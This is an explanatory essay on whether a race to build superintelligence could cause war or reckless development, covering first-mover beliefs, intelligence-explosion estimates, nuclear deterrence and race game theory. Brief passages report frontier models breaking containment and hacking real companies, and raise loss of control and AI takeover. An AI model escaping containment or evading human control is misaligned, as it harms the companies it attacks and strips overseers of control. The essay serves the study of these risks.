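# The fear that a race to build superintelligence could cause catastrophe before anyone succeeds

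## What is feared, and where the fear came from

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. No such system exists, but leading AI companies are trying to build one, and many people worry about what it might do once it is running. A narrower fear is about the years before then. If governments and companies believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world permanently, they may do something catastrophic to be first or to stop someone else from being first.

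This is a claim about causes, and it runs in four steps:

1. A project to build superintelligence becomes known to its rivals.
2. The rivals believe that the first to finish will gain lasting dominance.
3. They hurry their own projects, or they sabotage or attack the other one.
4. Harm follows, although no superintelligence exists yet.

The fear depends mostly on step 2, the first-mover belief. Few technologies inspire a similar belief. The blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that the United States does not base any of its car policy on winning a "car race" against China, and that people who speak of an AI race are making assumptions they may never have examined.

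The belief that the first developer of superintelligence would dominate can do damage whether or not it is true. A government could bomb a data centre because of a mistaken forecast, for example. So it helps to ask separately whether the first developer would in fact dominate, whether the people in charge think so, and what they do as a result. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, makes a similar distinction on its blog between AI really being an arms race and people just racing. The distinction matters because "we have to win" is a common excuse for imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination, and that excuse is valid only if the incentives really are those of a race.

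### Harm with and without a finished system

A race to build superintelligence could cause harm even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. A state that fears a rival's project might attack it with cyberweapons or strike its data centres. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. Armed forces in a hurry might hand more decisions to machines, perhaps even decisions about nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. The United States and China would also find it much harder to cooperate on AI safety research while each was trying to beat the other.

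War could break out even if the rivals misjudge each other's AI capabilities, which are harder to count than planes and missiles. Rendall and colleagues note that present methods of assessing these capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could each conclude that they were ahead and go to war expecting to win, or one could be alarmed by a lead that its rival did not have.

Other harm would come from a rushed system. Rendall and colleagues assume that unsafe AI is faster and easier to build than safe AI. A race then takes time, money and people away from alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

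A rushed AI system can hurt people without being superintelligent. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report from Washington State's public affairs network, describes tests in which frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, broke containment and hacked into real companies. These incidents alone don't show whether competition caused the lapses. In the most extreme case, haste produces a superintelligence that nobody controls. Somebody has then succeeded in building one, so this is a borderline case, but it belongs here because the carelessness came earlier, during the race.

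Making a rushed project safer may do nothing to prevent war, and could even make war more likely. If engineers learned how to keep a superintelligence obedient, a rushed project would become less dangerous to everyone. But a rival government would have more reason to attack it, because that government fears a superintelligence that obeys another country.

### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. An example would be a single program that could do the work of both a tax lawyer and a software engineer. A superintelligence would be far more capable. It might, for example, outdo the best human teams at biology, military planning and the design of its own successor. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI systems that improve AI systems could set off rapid, self-reinforcing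 progress, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. This is why some people think a lead of a few months could matter so much.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and power large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state that could destroy all its rivals' nuclear weapons before they were fired, and then dictate terms, would have such an advantage.

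A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A government that strikes a data centre because it expects the project inside to succeed in three years is attacking preventively. A preemptive attack responds to a strike the attacker thinks is imminent, as when a government fires because it believes enemy missiles will launch within the hour. Writers on AI often blur the two. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, an August 2024 essay, warns that China might act "pre-emptively" if it takes the threat of Western domination through AI seriously, though such an attack would be preventive by these definitions. An intelligence explosion would make the distinction less clear, since a rival who looked three years from success might suddenly look three weeks away.

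In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose a country builds an enormous computing cluster to defend its networks. Its neighbour cannot tell what the cluster is for and builds a bigger one, and now both have more to fear. This is a dilemma rather than plain aggression because neither country wanted to attack anyone.

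### How the idea spread, 2014 to 2026

Bostrom brought most of these ideas together in his book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. He supplied the vocabulary and argued that one project might get far enough ahead to take over the world. Rendall and colleagues cite the book for that possibility and for the observation that states have gone to war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The belief in a first-mover advantage and the motive for attack therefore appeared in print together from the start, though at that point mainly for readers interested in the far future.

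The belief acquired a famous slogan on 1 September 2017, when Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, told students, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He was speaking of AI in general. The Associated Press, in *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world* (2017), also reported that he then warned it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how. Three days later, Fortune (2017) complained that some outlets had turned this into a Russian plan to take over the world with AI, but the slogan stayed in circulation longer than the correction. Putin's remark gave the belief more authority because he was a head of state with a nuclear arsenal.

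The same year, China's government published a national AI plan that aimed to make the country a world leader in the field by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to that plan, which technology and defence circles in the United States noticed at once. The slides for *AGI: Racing and cooperating* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) put Putin's sentence next to a Chinese aim "to build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI". The pairing is somewhat misleading, because a first-mover advantage in an industry may mean customers, patents and talent, which fall far short of ruling the world.

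Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on existential risk at Cambridge, had by then already co-written the paper that set out the worry most clearly, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). It dates from November 2017, ten weeks after Putin's remark, and shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed that the language of a race was spreading, sometimes in a military context, and that real changes in strategy lay behind some of it. The paper separates three sources of risk.

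The first danger is the rhetoric of a race. A minister who announces that the country is in a race makes it harder for a regulator to ask for a slower release, even if no rival is racing. Foreign governments that hear the announcement may start to hurry in response. The second danger is an actual race, in which developers cut corners on safety and governance and the risk of conflict grows. The third is that somebody wins, perhaps without any accident or war, and a single group then holds the technology and the power that goes with it.

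The fear is that rhetoric and racing could cause a catastrophe before anyone builds superintelligence. The expectation of victory drives both. Writers who try to frighten people away from racing by dwelling on how much power the winner would have may therefore persuade some of them to race.

In April 2019 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described a version of this fear that did not depend on superintelligence. In the summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article, CNAS (2019) argued that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, because that perception would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems. It also dismissed worries about a robot uprising. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can therefore still accept that belief in a race could lead to harm.

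In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Axios' summary, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), highlighted his claim that superintelligence would be America's most important national defence project. Bostrom had described a possibility, but Aschenbrenner named China as the rival, gave dates, and urged the US to compete hard. He also saw the danger, and asked in the same passage whether the free world would avoid destroying itself along the way.

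In *Against racing to AGI*, an academic reply from July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in no actor's interest, not even the likely winner's, because it raises many risks at once and because a decisive advantage may be harder to get than it looks. They allow that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, since each side can influence what the other does.

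The fear reached a mass audience in 2026. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post showed 170 million views when Smith (2026) reproduced it a few days later in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. On 10 September the Bangor Daily News, a daily paper in Maine, ran an opinion piece titled *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026). Shortly before China's president, Xi Jinping, met Donald Trump in Washington that month, Chris Hyams (2026) urged the two governments to treat AI safety as a shared priority in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*. Hyams used to run the jobs site Indeed and sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI regulation.

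This added little to the argument, but it changed the audience. It also shifted the emphasis, because Coxon and those who echoed him feared what a company might build in a hurry and hardly worried that a government might bomb the company first.

### Who holds the fear, and who rejects it

Mostly researchers fear the full chain of events, including sabotage and war. Rendall and colleagues hold a nearly complete version of this fear. Many more people share the part about haste. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, replying to Coxon's post, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long worried about superintelligence, told TVW that building it with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". That is a fear of the system itself, and it would apply even if only one company in the world were building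 it. Racing makes the danger worse by reducing the time in which somebody might learn to build it safely. Katja Grace argued in TIME in May 2023 that one side can at least hope to win an ordinary arms race, whereas in this one the winner may be the AI itself and rushing may be the losing move.

Among officials, the belief that whoever wins the AI race will dominate seems to be more common than the fear of what that belief could cause. Trump put it as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, takes a middle position. GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* summarises his proposal to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. Some legislators oppose the race. Late in 2026, after Meta's head of AI warned that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause in advanced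 development and a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* asserts that many politicians and defence planners in the US and China expect the winner to secure global dominance, but there is little public evidence for this in China's case.

It is harder to tell whether the general public shares this fear. Many Americans dislike AI, but the polls cited in Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* are about daily use, data centres and jobs, and people can object to those without having a view on preventive war.

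Critics reject different steps of the argument behind the fear. Some deny that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls himself a sceptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage" and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American success. Others deny that China is racing the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, now calls the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If his 2018 paper is right, that does not remove the danger, because even a false story of a race can start a real one.

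Another group thinks the whole subject is a distraction. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* treats the best-known race scenario as speculative science fiction, and Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects that theoretical catastrophes draw attention and regulation away from people AI is already hurting. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI". His worry overlaps with the risks that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed to victory in the race.

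Rendall and colleagues concede that policymakers who take superintelligence for science fiction have little reason to start a war over it, so their complacency may be preventing one for now. But the same policymakers may also underrate the risk of losing control of AI. If the evidence for an intelligence explosion became plain, they could lose their complacency very quickly, when a rival's project was already under way.

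## Would the first developer gain lasting dominance?

The prediction that the first developer of superintelligence would dominate the world depends on five claims: that somebody has a lead, that the lead grows, that the leader can turn it into military power, that this power overcomes even a rival's nuclear weapons, and that the advantage lasts. If the claims were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent. But they aren't independent, because very fast growth in AI capability would make the later claims more plausible. This is why so much of the argument is about speed.

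Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI*, requires "complete world domination". The United States has been the richest and best-armed country for decades without having anything like that. Bostrom thought the outcome would depend on how long it took to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If it took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before any other had started. If it took decades, several projects would probably make the transition at the same time. Most of the present dispute is about transitions that take months or a few years.

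### Whether anyone is ahead

Aschenbrenner, who made the best-known case for dominance in *Situational Awareness*, thought in 2024 that Western laboratories were well ahead and that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. But he expected China to become a strong competitor once its government took AGI seriously. He compared this to Google, which had seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was competing strongly a year and a half later. He also thought that electricity would limit the largest training clusters more than chips would, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire United States has.

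One country can be ahead on AI models and behind on power stations. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, tracks several gaps between a leader and a follower: the quality of their technology, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have. A government that only compares the best current models is measuring just one of these gaps.

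Leads may also be small because advancing the frontier takes more and more computing power and data, while a follower can match earlier results with much less. By one common estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If so, a follower who knows the same techniques and arrives a year late needs only a third as much. Followers can also "distil" a leader's model by training their own system on its answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take both points as a sceptical baseline, but add that a leader whose AI kept finding better algorithms might be an exception.

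It isn't clear that China is running the same race. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) describes Beijing's approach as a messy mix, in which AGI is a rising priority but not the goal it is in Silicon Valley. CNAS also warns that AGI might arrive gradually and out of sight, so one side could be ahead without either side knowing.

### Whether the lead would grow

Suppose two projects improve at the same pace, with one six months ahead, and capability, measured for example by the length of task a system can finish, doubles every four months. Six months is one and a half doublings, so the leader is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable. The ratio stays at 2.8 for as long as both projects keep up that pace.

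Suppose the leader's AI systems take over most of its research, and its capability starts to double every month. The follower reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader's capability has doubled six times, so it is 64 times as capable as the follower, even though its lead in time is still six months.

If the fast phase continues for both, the ratio stays at 64. If it stops, perhaps because the leader has run out of chips or good ideas, the follower goes through the same six doublings and has nearly caught up half a year later. The leader's advantage then lasts only about as long as its original head start. This example illustrates why Aschenbrenner thinks dominance would ordinarily require a lead of years, but only months if there is an intelligence explosion. The numbers are invented, though, and a system that scores 64 times higher on some measure does not make its owner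 64 times as powerful.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out whether such a fast phase has begun. They ask whether AI could keep speeding up AI progress if nothing else grew, including the number of researchers and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capability becomes infinite in finite time.

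The loop they study has three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage change in the effect when the cause changes by 1 per cent. The loop keeps accelerating progress if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1.

- **From research effort to algorithms: about 1.** In recent years algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while staff and computing also roughly tripled.
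- **From algorithms to capability: about 6.5.** This comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. On this figure, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- **From capability to research effort: unknown.** Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on this link.

The unknown link has to be at least 0.15, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. That means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least about 15 per cent. Researchers have had to triple their effort each year to triple efficiency. If staff and chips stop growing, the AI alone has to supply that tripling.

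To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when the earlier model came out. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Four to the power of one-sixteenth is 1.09, so the gain per point is about 9 per cent, well short of 15 per cent. At 9 per cent, tripling efficiency would produce AI that slightly less than doubles the research effort, and progress would slow unless people added staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably lower still.

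This is good evidence that an explosion is not already under way, but it isn't very robust. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be rising. If nearly all of the fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold each year rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. However, technical workers in a 2026 survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the nine economists called the calibration "very loose" and said that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

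Other evidence from 2026 comes mostly from the AI companies. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. Anthropic also reported that each of its engineers was merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison describes an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August (Willison 2026).

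Most of these figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and are weaker evidence of how much faster the research goes. Someone with $600 worth of agents may be getting far more done, or may be paying for agents that repeat each other's work. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a lot of this repetition. It argues that the more agents and computing a company uses on a problem, the more it loses to friction, so progress will look more linear than exponential. Self-reports are a weak check on this. An influential 2025 experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

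Even complete automation of AI research might not set off an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" do so, but Cunningham and colleagues show why that doesn't follow. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them practically free, the total cost halves, and improving that process further has almost no value until somebody improves the other. AI may be especially good at jobs with quick, clear tests, such as making code run faster, and much worse at the rest. It may also find algorithms that help only on larger clusters than anyone has built, and then progress has to wait until those clusters are built.

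*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to expect these feedback loops to produce rapid growth. Its model includes other sectors, so AI also improves hardware research and the extra wealth pays for more research. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere, simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. The two papers, both co-written by Halperin, are compatible because the other estimates how strong the feedback is now, while this one models what would happen after a degree of automation that nobody has reached.

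### From better AI to better armies

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for military dominance is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly the same number of troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. *Situational Awareness* claims that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

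If a century of progress fits into ten years, a two-year lead equals about twenty years of ordinary progress, which matches the gap in the Gulf War. But a six-month lead equals only about five years, and an army whose equipment is five years older than its enemy's doesn't usually lose in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner's case that a lead of months would be decisive therefore also depends on an intelligence explosion and on weapons that need little manufacturing, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small swarms of drones that threaten its leaders, or engineered diseases.

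The example also assumes that the leader has already fielded the new equipment. The coalition had spent decades designing and buying its weapons and training people to use them. The political scientist James Fearon concentrates on this step in his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if an AGI produced a brilliant plan for drone swarms, somebody would still have to build factories, settle thousands of details, and get a military organisation full of people with conflicting interests to change how it works. Fearon suspects that the greatest military gains would go to whoever used AGI to make their arms industry far more efficient, and he thinks this depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

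Civilian experience so far supports him. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, even though AI capabilities rose enormously in that time. A superintelligence might be much better than today's chatbots at getting around obstacles, and Aschenbrenner expects robots to do the building. But the robots would also have to be made in factories, so the first generation would be slow to arrive.

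CNAS takes a similar view and puts it in terms of exchange. A country with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence. The AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks, and do them more cheaply than the alternatives. Sometimes the conversion might not work at all. CNAS names five ways in which AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
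- more influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects further downstream

Some items on the list could reduce the leader's power. A government that lost control of its own AI could hardly dominate other countries. Social upheaval could also weaken the leading country, and CNAS wants American policymakers to plan programmes that cushion the shock. The gains are also uncertain. Fearon doubts that AGI could make large majorities abroad think what its owner wanted, and expects it to produce more distrust and division.

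CNAS also divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. The argument for dominance depends on how much the leader can do while it alone has AGI. Slow factories matter a great deal if that phase lasts six months, but not much if it lasts ten years.

Fearon accepts that AGI would still change conventional war. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He worries most about a side that could fix every vulnerability in its own networks while shutting down the enemy's command systems, though he does not know whether that is realistic. Overall, he guesses that AGI would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground and would become easier to see and hit. These changes could decide who controls a territory such as Taiwan, but they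 would not amount to world domination.

### What nuclear weapons do to the argument

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, but the United States, Russia and China all have second-strike capability, meaning they can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. They keep some of their weapons where they are hard to find or hit, such as on submarines, on mobile launchers and in deep bunkers.

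If an attack destroyed 99 per cent of a country's 1,000 warheads, the remaining ten could still destroy ten cities. If each warhead independently had a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance that none would survive is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.93 per cent chance of destroying each one. In practice, the warheads' fates are linked, because one missed submarine may carry dozens and one successful hack could disable many at once. This makes the attack more of an all-or-nothing gamble, but not much more attractive.

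Missile defence would help the attacker, because a shield that stopped nine out of ten warheads would let through only one of ten that survived a first strike. Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* combines several such advantages. He thinks that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and that millions of mouse-sized drones could sneak in and sabotage the other side's weapons. Robot factories could then make thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. He concludes that a couple of years' lead "would mean complete dominance".

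Fearon thinks this very unlikely. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work almost perfectly at the same moment, and nobody can run a realistic test beforehand. An AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on assumptions about enemy secrets, and the leader would have no good way of knowing whether a prediction of success was right. If it was wrong, a president who ordered the attack could lose several cities. Fearon points out that the damage from a cyberattack on command systems would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered.

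The defender can also make the attacker's task harder, often cheaply. It can add decoys, choose routes at random, better isolate its command systems from outside networks, and keep bombers in the air. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a desperate government could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

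A believer in superintelligence can answer each of these moves by supposing a more capable AI, and Aschenbrenner does mention paradigms that we cannot yet imagine. Fearon objects that if people may assume any ability the laws of physics allow, no defence is possible and the only sensible policy is to destroy all such research everywhere. Even racing would be pointless, because people could not trust their own leaders with such power either. He does concede that an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons would defeat deterrence, and he has no answer to it.

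His argument is stronger against a slow leader than a fast one. Countermeasures take time, and a defender who doesn't know what the other side has invented may not start on them. But the attacker also has to build drones and interceptors in large numbers, which would be hard to hide. Attacks that need no factories, mostly hacking and manipulation, would be the most dangerous because they could come without warning.

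A much richer or better armed country cannot dictate terms to a rival as long as some of the rival's nuclear weapons survive. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but would be extremely dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He compares old-fashioned great-power war to wrestling, which the stronger side tends to win. He says a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win. If China had superintelligence and demanded that the United States give up its independence, the United States would probably accept a very high risk of nuclear war to keep it.

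Nuclear deterrence protects only countries with nuclear weapons or reliable nuclear allies. Most countries have neither, and a country with a large lead in AI might well be able to dominate them. That would fall short of Bostrom's definition, but it would still be bad for the people in those countries.

### Whether the advantage would last

Copying and competition shrink any technological lead, while profits and experience can make it grow. If, for example, copying closes 30 per cent of the gap each year and reinvestment widens it by 20 per cent, the gap shrinks by about 10 per cent a year and halves in about seven years. If the rates are reversed, the gap doubles in about the same time. A modest change in these rates can therefore determine whether an early lead disappears or becomes permanent.

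Those figures are made up, but Sytsma runs thousands of simulations of the same contest. Rivals converge in some, while in others even a modest initial lead grows into what he calls a decisive economic advantage, where the follower becomes less and less able to compete. An intelligence explosion is enough to cause this, but a country could also pull away because wide use of its AI supplied data for better AI, or because its profits paid for chips and power stations that the follower could not match. The follower does best by responding while the gap is small, and has a better chance of stopping a lead built on accumulation than one driven by an intelligence explosion.

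Sytsma's model covers only economics, leaves out loss of control, and assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly. It shows that a permanent lead is possible, but not how likely one is. Even if one country gained such a lead, a nuclear-armed rival could be hopelessly behind economically and still be too dangerous to conquer.

Theft could shorten a lead much more abruptly. The "weights" of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the system without paying to train it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose fifth level means being able to stop top-priority operations by the best-equipped states. They put AI companies at levels two to three and doubt that any quick fix would get them to four or five. Aschenbrenner also thought in 2024 that China could easily steal the key algorithms,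 or take an automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. His prediction of lasting American dominance therefore depends on much better security than he saw at the time. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

How much a thief gains from stealing a model depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every four months, the developer's current model is only 1.7 times as capable as one stolen three months ago, which is a small gap. If capability doubles every month, it is 8 times as capable. The thief also needs enough chips to run the system and enough skill to improve it. Theft therefore does more to preserve a balance when progress is steady than when it is explosive, which is the case where people most fear dominance.

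Today's AI companies keep catching up with one another, as Google did after ChatGPT, which shows that leads can be short at the present pace of progress and degree of openness. Both could change. Google and OpenAI are also in the same country, so Google's recovery is weak evidence about the gap between the United States and China. Companies hire each other's staff and sell access to their models, which lets rivals study them, but a government project could forbid both. Companies also don't normally try to destroy a competitor's power supply, whereas a state with a temporary lead might use it to cut off a rival's chips or cripple its research. On the other hand, states have spy agencies and can spend years catching up without making a profit.

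Some governments may not want to be first. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND and another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might prefer to be a "fast follower". It could let the Americans spend the money and make the mistakes, steal what it could, and then put AGI to better use. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. Mueller expects major economies and militaries to take more than a few years to integrate AGI widely after it arrives, which would give a fast follower plenty of time.

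Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different difficulty, which is that a small lead may not be decisive. If AI capability came in levels, level 16 might give no decisive advantage over level 15, even if level 30 would. A country that wants to dominate would then have to get many levels ahead while its rivals copy it, steal from it and perhaps sabotage its data centres. The obvious way to do this is through an intelligence explosion, but that would leave very little time to check whether the new systems do what their owners want. The faster the leader advances, the greater the risk that nobody controls its AI, in which case the world might be dominated by someone or something other than the government that expected to dominate it.

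That is a serious objection to racing, but it doesn't show that dominance is impossible. A developer might get lucky, or the technical problem of control might turn out to be easier than it looks. The developer could then use the large lead that rapid growth had given it.

History is little help in choosing between these views. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not come to rule the world, but it could not use those weapons to design better ones at an increasing pace, as a developer might with superintelligence.

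### Which claims are weakest

The claim about nuclear retaliation is the weakest, at least for a lead of months. It depends on the success of a nearly perfect attack that nobody can rehearse, against a government with strong reasons to stop it. The claim that better AI quickly turns into military power is also doubtful, because much of the work is building things and reorganising people. Hacking is the main exception, so that part of Aschenbrenner's case deserves the most attention.

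Whether a lead would grow is less certain. According to the best available calculation, the feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but using a different published estimate for one input would reverse that result. Researchers can keep checking as each new model provides another data point. AI companies could settle much of the dispute by publishing how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues include this breakdown in their wish list of data that companies could feasibly share.

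No one can run a comparable check on a disarming strike, or on human control over a superintelligence, before someone tries it. How long a lead would last is also hard to test in advance, because today's evidence comes from relatively open companies during a period of steady progress. Based on what we know now, a first developer seems unlikely to dominate every nuclear power within about a year. It is considerably easier to imagine a first developer gaining a long economic lead, or dominating countries without nuclear protection.

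## How a known rival and a winner-takes-all prize change the care developers take

A developer with no competitors loses little by spending another six months on safety tests, but one with a close rival may lose the race. If that developer also believes that second place is worthless, it has a reason to skip the tests even though it knows they matter. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how strong that reason is. Their models can show which beliefs would make carelessness rational, but they can't predict what a particular company or government will do.

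### A race between two developers

Most of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

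A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is between 0 and 1. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but it measures the winner's advantage, meaning how much better it is to finish first than to have a rival finish safely. If two companies both held the first-mover belief that the winner would take everything, their e would be close to 1 even if they were on friendly terms.

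Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level slightly below s − D. It has two options:

- Overtake the leader. The runner-up's AI then works with a probability of about s − D, so this option is worth about s − D.
- Let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and its success is worth 1 − e to the runner-up, so this option is worth s(1 − e).

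Overtaking is better if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore win with a safety level of at most D/e. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

If the gap is 0.3 and e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. For the same gap, if e is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the risk is 40 per cent. If e is 0.3 or less, there is no risk.

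*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches the same formula as a special case of a more general model. It also gives the runner-up's safety level, which is (1 − e) times the leader's. When the gap is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the runner-up's safety level is 0.3. The two teams' scores are then equal, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

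A false belief could therefore do a lot of damage. If the winner's advantage is really 0.5 but both teams believe it is 1, that mistake alone raises the risk of disaster from 40 to 70 per cent. Overestimating the rival has a similar effect. If e is 0.5 and a leader that is 0.3 ahead thinks it is only 0.1 ahead, it will choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.6.

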